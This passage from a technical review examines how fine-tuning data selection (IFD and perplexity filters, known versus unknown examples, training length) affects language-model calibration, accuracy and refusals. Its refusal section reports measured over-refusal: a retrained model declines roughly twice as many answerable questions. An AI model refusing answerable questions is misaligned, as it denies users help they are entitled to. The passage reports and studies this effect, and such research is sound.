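| Ambiguous | Flan-PaLM | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.137 | 52.9% |

Instruction tuning increased ECE in three of the four comparisons. The exception was likelihood on unambiguous questions. Cole and colleagues nevertheless say in their text that ECE by likelihood got worse. Yet the tuned model could answer far more questions at the required accuracy, because it was right more often.

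Both sets of findings can be true because accuracy and calibration are different measures, but that difference doesn't fully explain the results. If unknown examples always made models less accurate but better calibrated, Wang and colleagues should have seen accuracy fall as the share of unknown examples rose. Instead, accuracy followed no clear trend across the mixes and improved when they deleted known examples, so the experiments must differ in some other way.

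### Multiple choice and long answers

SliCK labels a question Unknown when a model never answers it correctly, but the label means something different in a multiple-choice test. A model guessing at random among four options would get all 160 sampled answers wrong only about once in $10^{20}$ tries, so an Unknown question in OpenBookQA is almost always one where the model consistently chooses a particular wrong option.

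A model can fail a trivia question every time just because it has never learned the fact and its guesses are scattered over hundreds of possible answers. Training on Unknown trivia therefore mostly adds new facts, while training on Unknown multiple-choice questions corrects confident mistakes, which could plausibly make a model less sure of itself.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found better calibration with unknown examples on MedMCQA, where the model had no options to choose from. But the answers in that dataset are still short. For long answers, the nearest evidence is Si and colleagues' small overconfidence test, in which the NOVA model was less confident in its worst answers than the IFD model. If known training data always caused overconfidence, the NOVA model should have been more confident. The test isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support applying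 Wang and colleagues' result to long answers.

### Task patterns and isolated facts

Unknown examples can also differ in how much they teach a model about other questions. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately used isolated facts, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. Learning one capital doesn't help the model with another, so they expected little generalization from unknown examples and assumed that known examples teach only the format of the task.

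A model may get a science question wrong because it reasons badly or misunderstands what kind of answer the test requires. Correcting either problem could help it answer other questions. Accuracy and confidence would then rise together, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues also found that penalizing confidence on unknown medical examples lowered accuracy on other tasks, which suggests that those examples taught the model something general.

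If this explanation is right, training on unknown but isolated facts should worsen calibration as well as accuracy, because the model would become more confident as it memorized the training answers without getting better at new questions. MedMCQA is a partial test, since many medical questions depend on separate facts about drugs and diseases. But unknown examples improved calibration there too. A better test would measure ECE in an experiment like Gekhman and colleagues' or Kaplan and colleagues', where the facts really are isolated.

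### Length of training

Both kinds of harm come mainly from longer training, as Gekhman and colleagues found for unknown facts and Wang and colleagues found for known ones. Stopping training early may therefore avoid most of both harms, which would make the choice between known and unknown examples matter less.

Other results suggest that training length affects confidence. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, average token probability rose from one epoch to the next for 51 to 68 percent of answers, depending on the model and task, often without the answers improving. Over the full course of training on reading comprehension, 51 percent of Llama 3.1's answers became more confident but worse, while 12 percent became less confident but better.

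The same study varied the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000. With a fixed number of epochs, so that more examples also meant more steps, the number of examples significantly affected ranking in 31 of 216 combinations. With training fixed at 2,500 steps, it did so in only 13. Much of the apparent effect of dataset size may have come from longer training.

Training on a selected 5 percent of a dataset may still continue after accuracy levels off. In Wang and colleagues' OpenBookQA experiment, which used batches of two, accuracy levelled off after the model had seen about 400 examples. In three epochs on 5 percent of Alpaca, a model sees about 7,800 examples, including repeats. Alpaca is much more varied than OpenBookQA, so accuracy would probably take longer to level off, but it could easily do so before training ends.

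### Refusals

Multiple-choice tests require an answer to every question, so they don't show whether a model declines when it should. Becker and colleagues found that their models refused more often after training on known claims. To test whether those refusals were appropriate, they used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on a false premise, while those in NEC and RefuNQ ask about invented concepts.

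The table compares a model trained on the original responses with the Recall Rewrite model, trained on responses without the unknown claims. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Unanswerable refused: original | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: original | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
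| NEC | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

The Recall Rewrite model refused more of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused about twice as many of the questions it should have answered. It had become more likely to refuse in general, and only partly better at identifying questions it couldn't answer.

Refusals can make a model better calibrated on the questions it does answer, even if its token probabilities don't change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70 right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25. If it learns to refuse 20 of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5 percent, and the gap falls to 0.075. Training on known data could therefore reduce both hallucination and overconfidence in ordinary use while increasing ECE on a multiple-choice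 test. Becker and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because a count of refusals doesn't measure how confident the model was in its other answers.

### Predictions for each kind of filter

None of the IFD and perplexity selection studies described above reports ECE among its main results, so the effect of these filters on calibration has to be inferred from other experiments. The table lists the predictions inferred from each finding for high-IFD selection and for low-perplexity selection.

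| If this is what matters | High IFD | Low perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence keeps rising on answers the model already gives | Small or uncertain effect, since the selection can contain both likely and unlikely wording | More overconfidence, since training reinforces wording that is already likely |
| Less varied data harm calibration | More overconfidence if the selection covers fewer kinds of task | More overconfidence if stock responses and simple edits dominate |
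| Longer training harms calibration | Less overconfidence than with the full dataset, but no advantage over a random subset | The same |
| The model needs practice with short factual answers | Little change in confidence on trivia or multiple choice, because the filter tends to drop short answers | Depends on how many of the short responses state facts and how many copy the instruction |
| Unknown facts harm accuracy | More errors only if the filter raises the share of unknown facts | Fewer errors only if likely wording goes with known facts |

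The prediction for low perplexity is clearer, because most of the entries point towards overconfidence or depend only on the size of the subset. It is still uncertain, because Wang and colleagues studied known answers, and likely wording in long responses is a poor guide to known facts. But the loss rewards higher probability on any training text, whether or not it contains facts. Low-perplexity selection could therefore raise a model's token confidence in its usual phrasing without changing its factual knowledge. It might have less effect on confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers, or on confidence stated in words.

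Selecting for high IFD should have effects on calibration that partly offset each other. Open-ended tasks often score high, which should limit overconfidence, because a model can become certain of one story among thousands of possible ones only by memorizing it. But the perplexity form of IFD also gives high scores to very predictable responses, and a narrower range of tasks could make calibration worse. Most plausibly, a high-IFD subset would leave a model less overconfident than the full dataset does, mainly because training is shorter. The difference from a random subset of the same size would probably be small and could go either way.

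Refusals could make both predictions wrong. A stock apology is easy to predict after its first few words, with or without the instruction, so it could have a low perplexity and a high perplexity-ratio IFD. Either filter might therefore increase the share of refusals in the dataset. A model trained on that selection could learn to decline more often, whichever other examples the filter kept.

Testing these predictions requires measuring errors and confidence in the same models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tracks hallucination and miscalibration together during fine-tuning, but it changes calibration by repeating some training examples up to ten times and does not test IFD or perplexity filters. To test the filters, researchers could train copies of one base model separately on high-IFD, low-perplexity and random subsets of the same size, for the same number of steps.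 They would need to report factual precision, refusals, ECE and AUROC for each model.

GRAPE's approach would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could keep every instruction and train one model on the most likely correct response to each, and another on the least likely correct response of similar length. Because the instructions would be the same, any difference in calibration would have to come from the responses. If the model trained on likely responses were more overconfident but no more accurate, familiar wording would be a probable cause, even if both sets contained the same number of known facts.
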